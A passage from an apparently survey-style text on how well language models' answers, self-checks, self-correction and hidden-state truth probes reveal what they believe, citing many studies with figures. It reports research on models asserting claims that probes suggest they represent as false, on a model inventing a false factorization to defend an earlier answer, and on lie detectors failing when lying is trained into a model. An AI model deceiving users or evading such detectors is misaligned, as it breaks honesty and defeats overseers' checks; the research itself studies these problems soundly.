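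Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was right. In one example, the question was who the third president of the United States was. The model saw Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and was asked whether James Monroe was correct. Seeing the list improved the model's judgments considerably on short-answer tasks, but less on programming and mathematical word problems. Some of the gain may come from the model favoring the answer that appears most often in the list.

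Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than average, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering.

P(True) requires an extra query, unlike the probability of the answer's own words. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two in five small models. On difficult science questions, switching from the average log-probability per token to P(True) raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's fell from 0.614 to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. We would expect this pattern if a check catches slips but not misconceptions, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

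### When a model rejects its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*). Researchers call a disagreement between a model's answer and its judgment of that answer the generator-validator gap.

A model that accepts everything would get a perfect score if the score were just the share of its own answers that it accepts. To avoid this, Li and colleagues either asked a model for both a right and a wrong answer and had it judge them, or had it choose between two texts in random order. Guessing scores about 50% on these tests. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B 59.9%.

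A model's check can conflict with its earlier output because the output was wrong, not because the model's judgment changed. In one example, a model was asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. It praised the right to bear arms, then judged that a supporter of the amendment was the more likely author. That judgment was reasonable, and the inconsistency arose because the model hadn't followed the original instruction.

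*RankAlign*, by Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), measures the gap across many possible answers, including those the model is unlikely to give. For a thing *z* and a possible answer *A*, it compares two log-odds:

validator(*z*, *A*) = log( P("yes") / P("no") ), after a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?"

generator(*z*, *A*) = log( P(*A*) / (1 − P(*A*)) ), after an opening such as "A poodle is a kind of"

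In practice, P(*A*) is the probability of the answer's first token. Its log-odds need not equal the log-odds of the model saying "yes" to the answer. For example, a first token with a probability of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.6, while a "yes" nine times as likely as "no" has log-odds of 2.2. The measure is the correlation between the two log-odds, which is high if the model more strongly accepts the answers it is more likely to write.

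| Task (Gemma-2-2B) | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a thing's category | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Substituting a word in a sentence | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Trivia | – | 0.19 | – |
| Last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | – |

The first column looks better partly because the model separates right answers from wrong ones in both formats. The agreement is much weaker among the right answers alone and among the wrong answers alone.

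A low correlation is not necessarily a fault. Gemma strongly accepts that a poodle is a mammal but is fairly unlikely to write "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of", because "dog" is the more usual word, as with the golden retriever. The olive example is a clearer conflict, because "fruit" is Gemma's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

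Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to rank their verdicts in the same order as their answers. This raised the correlation between the two by 0.32 on average, and from 0.76 to 0.94 for categories. Accuracy sometimes fell as agreement rose. On trivia, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and it became much worse at producing them. Training models to match their answers to their verdicts instead closed less of the gap. They suggest that the answers may be better calibrated than the verdicts, because a model learns to predict text in its original training and learns to give verdicts mostly later.

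### How the gap develops

Davidson and colleagues studied the gap by inventing 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, that could not have been in the models' earlier training. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, all written as statements. They then tested whether each model could give the cure when asked, accept the right cure, and reject a wrong one.

The models consistently became able to check a fact before they became able to produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. Both results suggest that a model can hold enough information to recognize a fact but not enough to recall it.

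Checking did worse in the last experiment. The researchers rewrote the training sentences to give each question a new answer and trained the models again. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new text included no statement that the old answer was wrong. Someone relying on yes/no questions would conclude that the models believed two incompatible things, while someone asking open questions would see only the new answer.

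Larger models show similar patterns with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average of 84%. Part of this gap comes from the format, since a model that knew half the scores and flipped a coin for the rest would average 75% on the checks. The remaining nine points are better evidence that GPT 5.4 recognized scores it could not recall. Giving it more time to reason did not close the gap, and made it more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

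### Do stronger models check better?

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With no answers to compare against, they wanted models to screen each other's attempts. They tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers, and found that as models got stronger, their accuracy at checking answers rose faster than their accuracy at answering. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers.

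Those percentages make checking look easier than it was. In a more detailed test on 500 answers, the published rates imply that only 65 were right, so a model that rejected everything would have been correct 87% of the time. It is more informative to compare how often a model accepts right answers and wrong ones. These figures, calculated from the published rates, are for a simple request to judge whether the answer is correct:

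| Model | Correct verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 91% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 24% | 97% | 87% |
| o3 | 58% | 78% | 45% |

Claude's verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. Those of o3 were far more informative, but its overall accuracy was still well below what rejecting every answer would have achieved.

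Under a stricter procedure, in which an answer had to pass several rounds of checks by two models, 40% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 13% of all answers. But the procedure also rejected three quarters of the right answers. On the unsolved questions themselves, people reviewed 91 answers that had passed a similar check and found ten correct. Many of the other answers cited references that did not exist.

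Nie and colleagues also found that models overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Self-querying may have the same bias, because the model judges only its own claims.

### Shared blind spots

A model might favour its own answers because it recognizes them as its own, or because it makes the same mistake twice. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tried to distinguish these explanations using six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them.

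On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. A model that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

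Hiding the author therefore isn't enough to remove the problem, and neither is hiding the answer. When a model that had made an error checked itself by answering the question again without seeing its earlier answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

Jin and colleagues got better results by changing the question. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the original answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The gain is modest, but it suggests that some checks work because they are easier than answering the original question, as with looking for one detail or substituting a number into an equation.

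A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker safeguard. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

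### Asking a model to correct itself

If a model's check were reliably better than its answer, asking it to review the answer should improve accuracy. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes became less accurate. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves without such feedback if the prompt is unbiased and the model always outputs its most likely token.

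Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used that token setting with newer models and found that the result depended on the task. This selection from their results gives every figure as a percentage of all questions:

| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
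| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logical formulas | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

In the formula task, a model must find true/false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them is hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula, and the models almost never abandoned a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned more than a quarter of its right answers and improved only slightly overall.

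A changed answer is weaker evidence of disbelief than a "no", because the request to reconsider may itself prompt the change. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little from reconsidering partly because they already correct themselves while reasoning.

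Training appears to matter for this. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own, its blind spot would be 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it. Tsui traced this to training data. In ordinary collections, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. The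 typical example contained 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

Tsui had inserted these errors. When the models were shown their own errors as if the user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Moving an error out of the model's reply therefore helps much less when the model made the error itself. Zhang and colleagues' much higher rates for GPT-4 and ChatGPT came from false claims the models had written to defend a hasty answer. Those claims were easy to check separately.

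Reasoning models check themselves more in some contexts than in others. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 46% of the time when the prompt included a long, unrelated text, and 21% of the time when it didn't. It also used fewer words such as "wait" when the text was included. A long conversation had a similar effect.

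A direct comparison of checking in a fresh context and checking with the full history was inconclusive. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors inserted into 30 programs, documents and scripts. The F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the old session scored 21.7%. Because Song inserted the errors, the test provides little evidence about mistakes that the model would repeat.

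### Which output shows what the model believes?

Gemma completes the sentence about olives with "fruit" and then denies that olives are fruit. Under the operational definition, only the denial counts, so Gemma doesn't believe that olives are fruit. But this is a decision about how to use the word "belief". It doesn't establish whether the completion or the denial better predicts what Gemma will say and do next.

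Someone could argue that a model's answer to an open question shows its belief, because open questions avoid the biases of yes/no questions. Results from Davidson and colleagues support this view. After they updated certain facts, the models' answers followed the update while their verdicts still endorsed the old facts. If the view is right, a model should give the same answer when the open question is reworded and rely on that answer in later reasoning. It should also often stop rejecting the answer when the yes/no question is reversed. However, models also write things because the task calls for them, as in the proof that a rabbit has six legs.

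A model's verdict on a claim may be more reliable than the claim because the verdict responds to a question about truth, whereas an answer also reflects common phrasing, instructions and what the model has already written. If so, rejected answers should be wrong more often than accepted ones, the model should still reject them when the question is reworded, and it should stop giving them once whatever prompted them is removed. GPT-4's false factorization of 10733 fits this view well, since the model wrote it to justify a "No" it had already given. The verdicts on updated facts are a poor fit, because a model that accepts both the old cure and the new one still has to choose between them when someone asks for the cure.

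Interpretationists would say that neither output alone shows what the model believes. They would look for the belief that best explains the model's answers, verdicts and choices together. They would often take a conflict to mean that the model has no settled belief. Conflicts should then be most common where repeated answers vary and yes-scores are near 0.5. A model should rarely give the same answer every time but firmly reject it under every wording. If this happened often, no single degree of belief could explain both outputs.

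Most of these experiments can't distinguish between the three views, because they compare one way of asking for an answer with one way of asking for a verdict. A better test would ask the open question several times in new conversations, then ask whether the answer is true and whether it is false. The verdict would be more reliable if Gemma said "fruit" only after one particular opening and denied it under every wording, while the answer would be more reliable if Gemma kept saying "fruit" and the denial disappeared when the question was reversed. The factorization and the updated facts already favor different kinds of output, so always trusting one kind would give the wrong result in one of those cases.

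## Do the answers agree with what probes find inside the model?

When a model gives an answer and then rejects it, its words alone may not show which response reflects what it believes. Researchers can also examine its hidden states. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that assigns a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe trained on the model's hidden states gives "no" the higher probability. Some researchers have taken such cases as evidence that a model can assert a claim it knows is false.

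### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers start with statements that people have labelled true or false. They run each statement through the model and save a hidden state, usually the one for the last token, since it has received information from the whole sentence. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

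*p*(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights and σ is the logistic function. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and the weights were 2 and −1 with no constant, the total would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

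The researchers then test the probe on new statements and compare its accuracy or AUC with that of the model's yes-scores. This comparison favours the probe because it has learned from many labelled examples, while the model is usually asked the question without being shown any.

### Why the two methods disagree

Liu and colleagues made this comparison with two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of correct results for GPT-J. For the science questions, "asking" means comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a right and a wrong answer. For the other two sets, it means comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false".

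| Questions | Asking the model | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The researchers distinguish three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In "deception", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is confidently right. They put the word in quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends to deceive anyone. In heterogeneity, probing and asking the model each do well on questions where the other does badly.

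Most disagreements were of the first or third kind. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and they were rarely both confident when they disagreed. Averaging the two beat the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and dataset, which would not happen if the probe already captured all the information in the answers.

CREAK was the exception, with a significant number of "deception" cases, though the probe also made many errors. But GPT-J's answers to these questions were only 50.4% accurate, about what guessing would give, so they carried almost no information. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt in each experiment and thought a better one probably existed, especially for CREAK. The 20-point gap may therefore reflect a poor prompt more than a concealed opinion.

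They also checked how much of the probe's accuracy came from its training, by fine-tuning GPT2-XL (training it further) on true question-and-answer pairs and then querying it. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. This doesn't prove that the original model already held the better answers, because fine-tuning may change what a model believes as well as how it answers. The same difficulty affects Entailer.

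### Ordinary questions and common misconceptions

In newer models, the two methods agree closely on some questions and hardly at all on others. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They compressed the hidden states to a few dimensions, chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones, and calculated the average position of each group. They then scored an answer by its distances to the two averages:

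score = *e*^(−*d*₁) / (*e*^(−*d*₁) + *e*^(−*d*₂)),

where *d*₁ is the distance to the average right answer and *d*₂ the distance to the average wrong one. An answer at distances of 1 and 2 would score 0.73. This simple measure did about as well as a trained probe.

For Qwen2-7B, they compared it with P(True). The figures are AUCs:

| Questions | P(True) | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
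| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.48 | 0.93 |

On the first three sets, reading the hidden states would add little to what asking the model reveals. On the misconceptions, P(True) was no better than guessing, while the internal measure did nearly as well as on the other sets. This gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper reports an AUC of 0.64 for P(True) with this model and dataset.

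Qwen may register that the misconception is false and repeat it anyway, perhaps because its training text often does. Or Qwen may believe the misconception, in which case the internal measure, built from correct labels, would be detecting some other difference between right and wrong answers. Cho and colleagues introduce their work with the first possibility, but their account of why P(True) fails is closer to the second. They write that a signal taken from the model's output "encodes the belief rather than its correctness".

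*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives an analogy that shows how the second explanation could work. Someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a hidden state might mark a popular myth as true, and a probe trained on correctly labelled myths would learn to read that mark as "false".

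If this were all the probe did, its AUC should be well below 0.5 on ordinary facts, where the same mark would usually accompany true statements. If it had found a general signal of truth, it should score nearly as well on ordinary facts as on misconceptions. The results fit neither prediction. When Cho and colleagues trained probes only on the misconceptions and tested them on the three sets of ordinary facts, the average AUC was 0.66 for Qwen2-7B and ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. The probes may have picked up a mixture of signals, some of them specific to this kind of question. One candidate is familiarity, since a statement that people often repeat is likely to be wrong in a set of questions about misconceptions and right in a collection of textbook facts.

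Cho and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. A probe given only the length of an answer had an AUC of 0.54. A probe trained on the original answers still reached 0.93 on reworded answers to new questions. However, the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" and left the content of the myths intact.

A better test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts and apply it to the misconceptions. On questions that the model answers correctly, its beliefs and the labels should mostly coincide, so training would not teach the probe to classify familiar claims as false. If the probe then classified the myths as false, that would support the view that the model represents them as false despite answering "yes". If it classified them as true, it would match the model's answers. Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out, which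 raised the average AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. But those averages cover only the three ordinary datasets. Until someone reports how a probe trained on ordinary facts performs on the misconceptions, the figure of 0.93 on misconceptions is compatible with both explanations.

### Answers the model never writes

Stronger evidence that models know more than they express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or which company makes a given product. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had a language model label each answer right or wrong. They define knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

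*K* = (number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of right–wrong pairs).

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computations gives a higher *K* than any score based on its output probabilities. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the answer's words, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

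One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

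Of the eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, P(True) ranks five correctly, so *K* is 0.625, and the probe ranks all eight correctly, so *K* is 1. In 1,000 attempts, Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses".

Across all questions, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score in every case, so asking the model whether an answer was true revealed more than the probability of the model writing that answer. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

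Gekhman and colleagues took more care than most to make the probe reflect what the model knew. They trained it mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, and kept the test facts out of the training data. The probe also had to rank several candidate answers to one question, which is harder to do with a general signal of uncertainty than classifying unrelated statements. Still, they compared a trained probe with untrained scores, as Liu and colleagues had, so fine-tuning the model to judge answers, or asking it in a better way, might close some of the gap.

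Even a perfect ranking doesn't show which claims the model accepts. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe in the Volvo example would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones, while P(True) would accept four, including two wrong ones. Gemma's self-queries give the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a yes-score of 0.98, so they don't hide it, but they fail to separate it from "BMW Group". The probe adds useful information about which of two accepted claims is better supported, but this isn't evidence that the model lied.

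### Checking the steps of an argument

Most of these tests use short factual answers, but self-querying is often used to check the steps of an argument. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built a probe that reads the hidden states from every layer while the model writes and estimates whether the current reasoning step is correct. They collected about 32,000 solutions to mathematical problems to train it. In one version, the model labelled the steps of its own solutions after seeing the correct final answer.

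The table shows how well different scores found the incorrect steps written by Qwen3-8B, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is larger when a score finds more of the errors with fewer false alarms. For random scores, it roughly equals the share of steps that are wrong, whereas AUC would be 0.5.

| Score | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
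| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Best separate scoring model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe with the model's own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

P(True) was almost useless for mathematical steps. The probe did far better and also worked on planning problems, which it had not seen in training. It slightly outperformed a version trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model; that version scored 0.582 overall.

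This is a good reason to use a probe instead of a self-query to find errors, but it is less informative about belief. The model labelled its steps with the answer key in view, so the labels record what it concluded after learning the right answer, not what it accepted while reasoning. It could have labelled a false step "incorrect" even if it had firmly believed that step at the time. The probe is also a small neural network, which can do more computation than a weighted sum. The more computation a probe does, the weaker its success is as evidence of how the model represents truth.

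### What else a probe might be reading

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of statements it is trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this using negation. They trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30B, using sentences about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested them on topics left out of the training data. On scientific facts, probes at three layers were right 81% to 83% of the time. When the researchers negated the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

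A probe that ignored the "not" would turn nearly all its correct classifications into errors and score about 18%. The real probes scored between that and chance. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences.

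More varied training data can remove some of these coincidences but not all, because researchers can train a probe only on claims they can label with confidence. In such a collection, the true claims will largely be the ones that are commonly believed, found in textbooks and accepted by scientists. A claim about a disputed question may be true without having these other properties, or have them without being true, and disputed questions are where it would be most useful to learn what a model thinks.

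Another kind of probe does without labels. It looks for a score that behaves consistently when a sentence is negated. For a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, training minimizes

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term requires the two scores to add up to 1, like the opposite questions in a self-query. The second stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. But a probe can satisfy both by giving every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated sentence a 0, without regard to truth. This is roughly what happened in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and it was right 55% of the time. They had first adjusted the hidden states to hide which sentences contained a negation, but this failed.

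A better adjustment might prevent this particular failure, but the underlying problem would remain because many properties obey the same rule. For example, the probability that a claim is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is not both also add up to 1. Consistency therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found truth, just as it doesn't prove that a model's answers are true.

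Probes also transfer poorly when the question format changes. Cho and colleagues tried their misconception probes on HaluEval, a dataset whose items include a passage as well as a question and an answer. The AUCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, worse than guessing. New probes trained on HaluEval itself reached at least 0.98, so the hidden states contained a signal separating right from wrong answers, but in a direction nearly unrelated to the one the old probes used. A researcher who applied the old probes to this dataset would often have concluded that the model believed the opposite of what it actually believed.

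The usual yes/no probe also can't register that a model has no opinion. Dies and colleagues gave their probes a third category for this. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions, and they too propose a probe with more than two categories.

### Four conditions for a belief

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein name four conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They proposed these conditions for representations that a probe might find, but it is also useful to apply them to yes/no answers.

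Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model is likely to have true beliefs, because we attribute beliefs to a model to help explain its success. Someone interpreting an unknown language would similarly start with remarks about the rain or the chairs in the room instead of monetary policy. Qwen2-7B's yes-scores and the internal measure both do well on ordinary questions. The misconceptions are a poor test of accuracy because a model trained on human text may well have picked up the errors, so a probe that is right about them isn't necessarily a better measure of belief than a mistaken "yes".

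Coherence requires the scores for a claim, its negation and its paraphrases to be consistent, and the same method to work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Neither probing nor questioning does well on this test. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations, and models often contradict themselves when asked opposite questions. A bad probe may have missed a coherent representation elsewhere in the model, whereas the model did produce the incoherent answers, although a user can sometimes remove the incoherence by rewording the question.

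Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation should work for claims about cities, numbers and job candidates. Self-queries are easy to apply across subjects because the question "Is this true?" works for any claim without new training, whereas the probes of Cho and colleagues needed examples from several datasets before they transferred well. But using the same question everywhere doesn't show that the representation is uniform, since a model could reach "yes" through quite different internal processes in different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition partly because researchers would have little use for a belief they had to look for in a different place for every sentence. They expect the condition to become easier to meet as methods improve.

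Use is the hardest condition to test. It requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write. A probe can find information that the model never uses, much as a doctor can estimate a person's age from an X-ray although the person doesn't use their bones to remember it. A "yes" from the model is the end product of its computation, so it can't by itself show what the model relied on to produce it, or whether the same thing guides anything else the model writes.

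### Changing what the probe reads

Testing whether the model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the hidden states along which true and false claims differ. The researcher asks the model whether a true claim is true, but changes the hidden state along that direction to the value typical of a false claim, leaving the prompt unchanged. If the yes-score falls, and equally large changes in other directions do not affect it, the answer depends at least partly on what the probe measures.

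Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment of this kind by Marks and Tegmark, in which the model had to label statements such as "Paris is in France" true or false. If performance dropped consistently after the change, that would be evidence that the model was using the representation. But it would show only that the direction influences whether the model answers "true" or "false", and a belief should influence other things as well. In an imagined example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. The researcher then pushes its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation influences its advice as well as its true-or-false labels. Experiments on models' decisions test a similar connection without altering the hidden states.

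Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it writes, and it has had real but limited effects on truthfulness. In an early example, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained separate probes on many small components of LLaMA 7B. The best probe classified answers to TruthfulQA with 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the components with the most accurate probes towards "true" at every token. The method raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

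Some of that may not be knowledge that the model already had but left out of its answers. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. They also report a 40-point gap in accuracy between their probes and LLaMA's own answers. Part of that gap may come from the format, since classifying a given answer is usually easier than writing one.

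Cho and colleagues found a smaller effect in Qwen2-7B. Without steering, the model answered 56% of the misconception questions wrongly. Steering towards "correct" reduced this to 52%, and steering the other way increased it to 61%. Steering in random directions changed the rate by less than a percentage point. Across six models, the difference between the two extremes of steering ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points, so the direction has some influence on what the models write. But if Qwen knew the right answers and only failed to express them, one might expect steering towards "correct" to fix more than a small fraction of its errors.

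The same paper reports two further interventions, both on saved hidden states. Removing the direction reduced a classifier's AUC to about 0.5, and swapping a few dimensions between right and wrong answers reversed the classification. These results show which part of the hidden state a classifier needs. They provide limited evidence about whether the model uses that part, because only the steering experiment tested what the model itself would write.

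A weak steering effect can also mislead in the opposite way, because the best direction for detecting a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the hidden state carries truth plus noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. But if only the first number affects the model's output, steering along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which has no effect.

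Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three recent models. They compared a range of directions given by

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of the two groups, Σ describes how the states vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects heavily for that variation, as the best probe in the example does. When λ is very large, it gives simply the difference between the averages. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each push until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

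For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. A researcher who steers along a good probe's direction and sees little change therefore cannot conclude that the model doesn't use the property, because that direction may just work poorly for steering.

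Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown" on questions the models had answered wrongly. They separated confident errors, where the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of five further attempts, from uncertain ones, where it did so at most twice. Both groups excluded questions the model had answered correctly in any attempt. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones. It rarely produced a correct answer, even on questions outside these groups that the model had answered correctly in another attempt.

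This resembles the effect of wording on yes/no questions, which is strongest when a model is undecided. It is also evidence against treating every wrong answer as suppressed knowledge. When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer and pushing it towards doubt has little effect, the simplest explanation is that it believes the answer.

When a model lies deliberately, its answers no longer express its beliefs, and probes may not reliably reveal them either. *Did you lie* tested detectors that use hidden states or output probabilities, and all of them became much less accurate when the lying was trained into the model instead of requested in the prompt.

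### Reading hidden states as text

A probe tests for a property that someone chose before training it. Newer tools translate a hidden state into a written description, so a researcher can look for things that nobody thought to label. In principle, such a tool could reveal that the hidden state represented an objection to a premise while the model answered "yes" to it.

A written description is easier to misread than a probe's score, because a sentence such as "the model doubts this claim" sounds like a report of a belief. It could instead be a guess based on the topic of the text, which the hidden state also encodes. One check is to change the hidden state and see whether the description and the model's answer change together. If only the description changes, it may reflect information that the model didn't use to produce its answer.

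## Does the model look inside itself when it answers?

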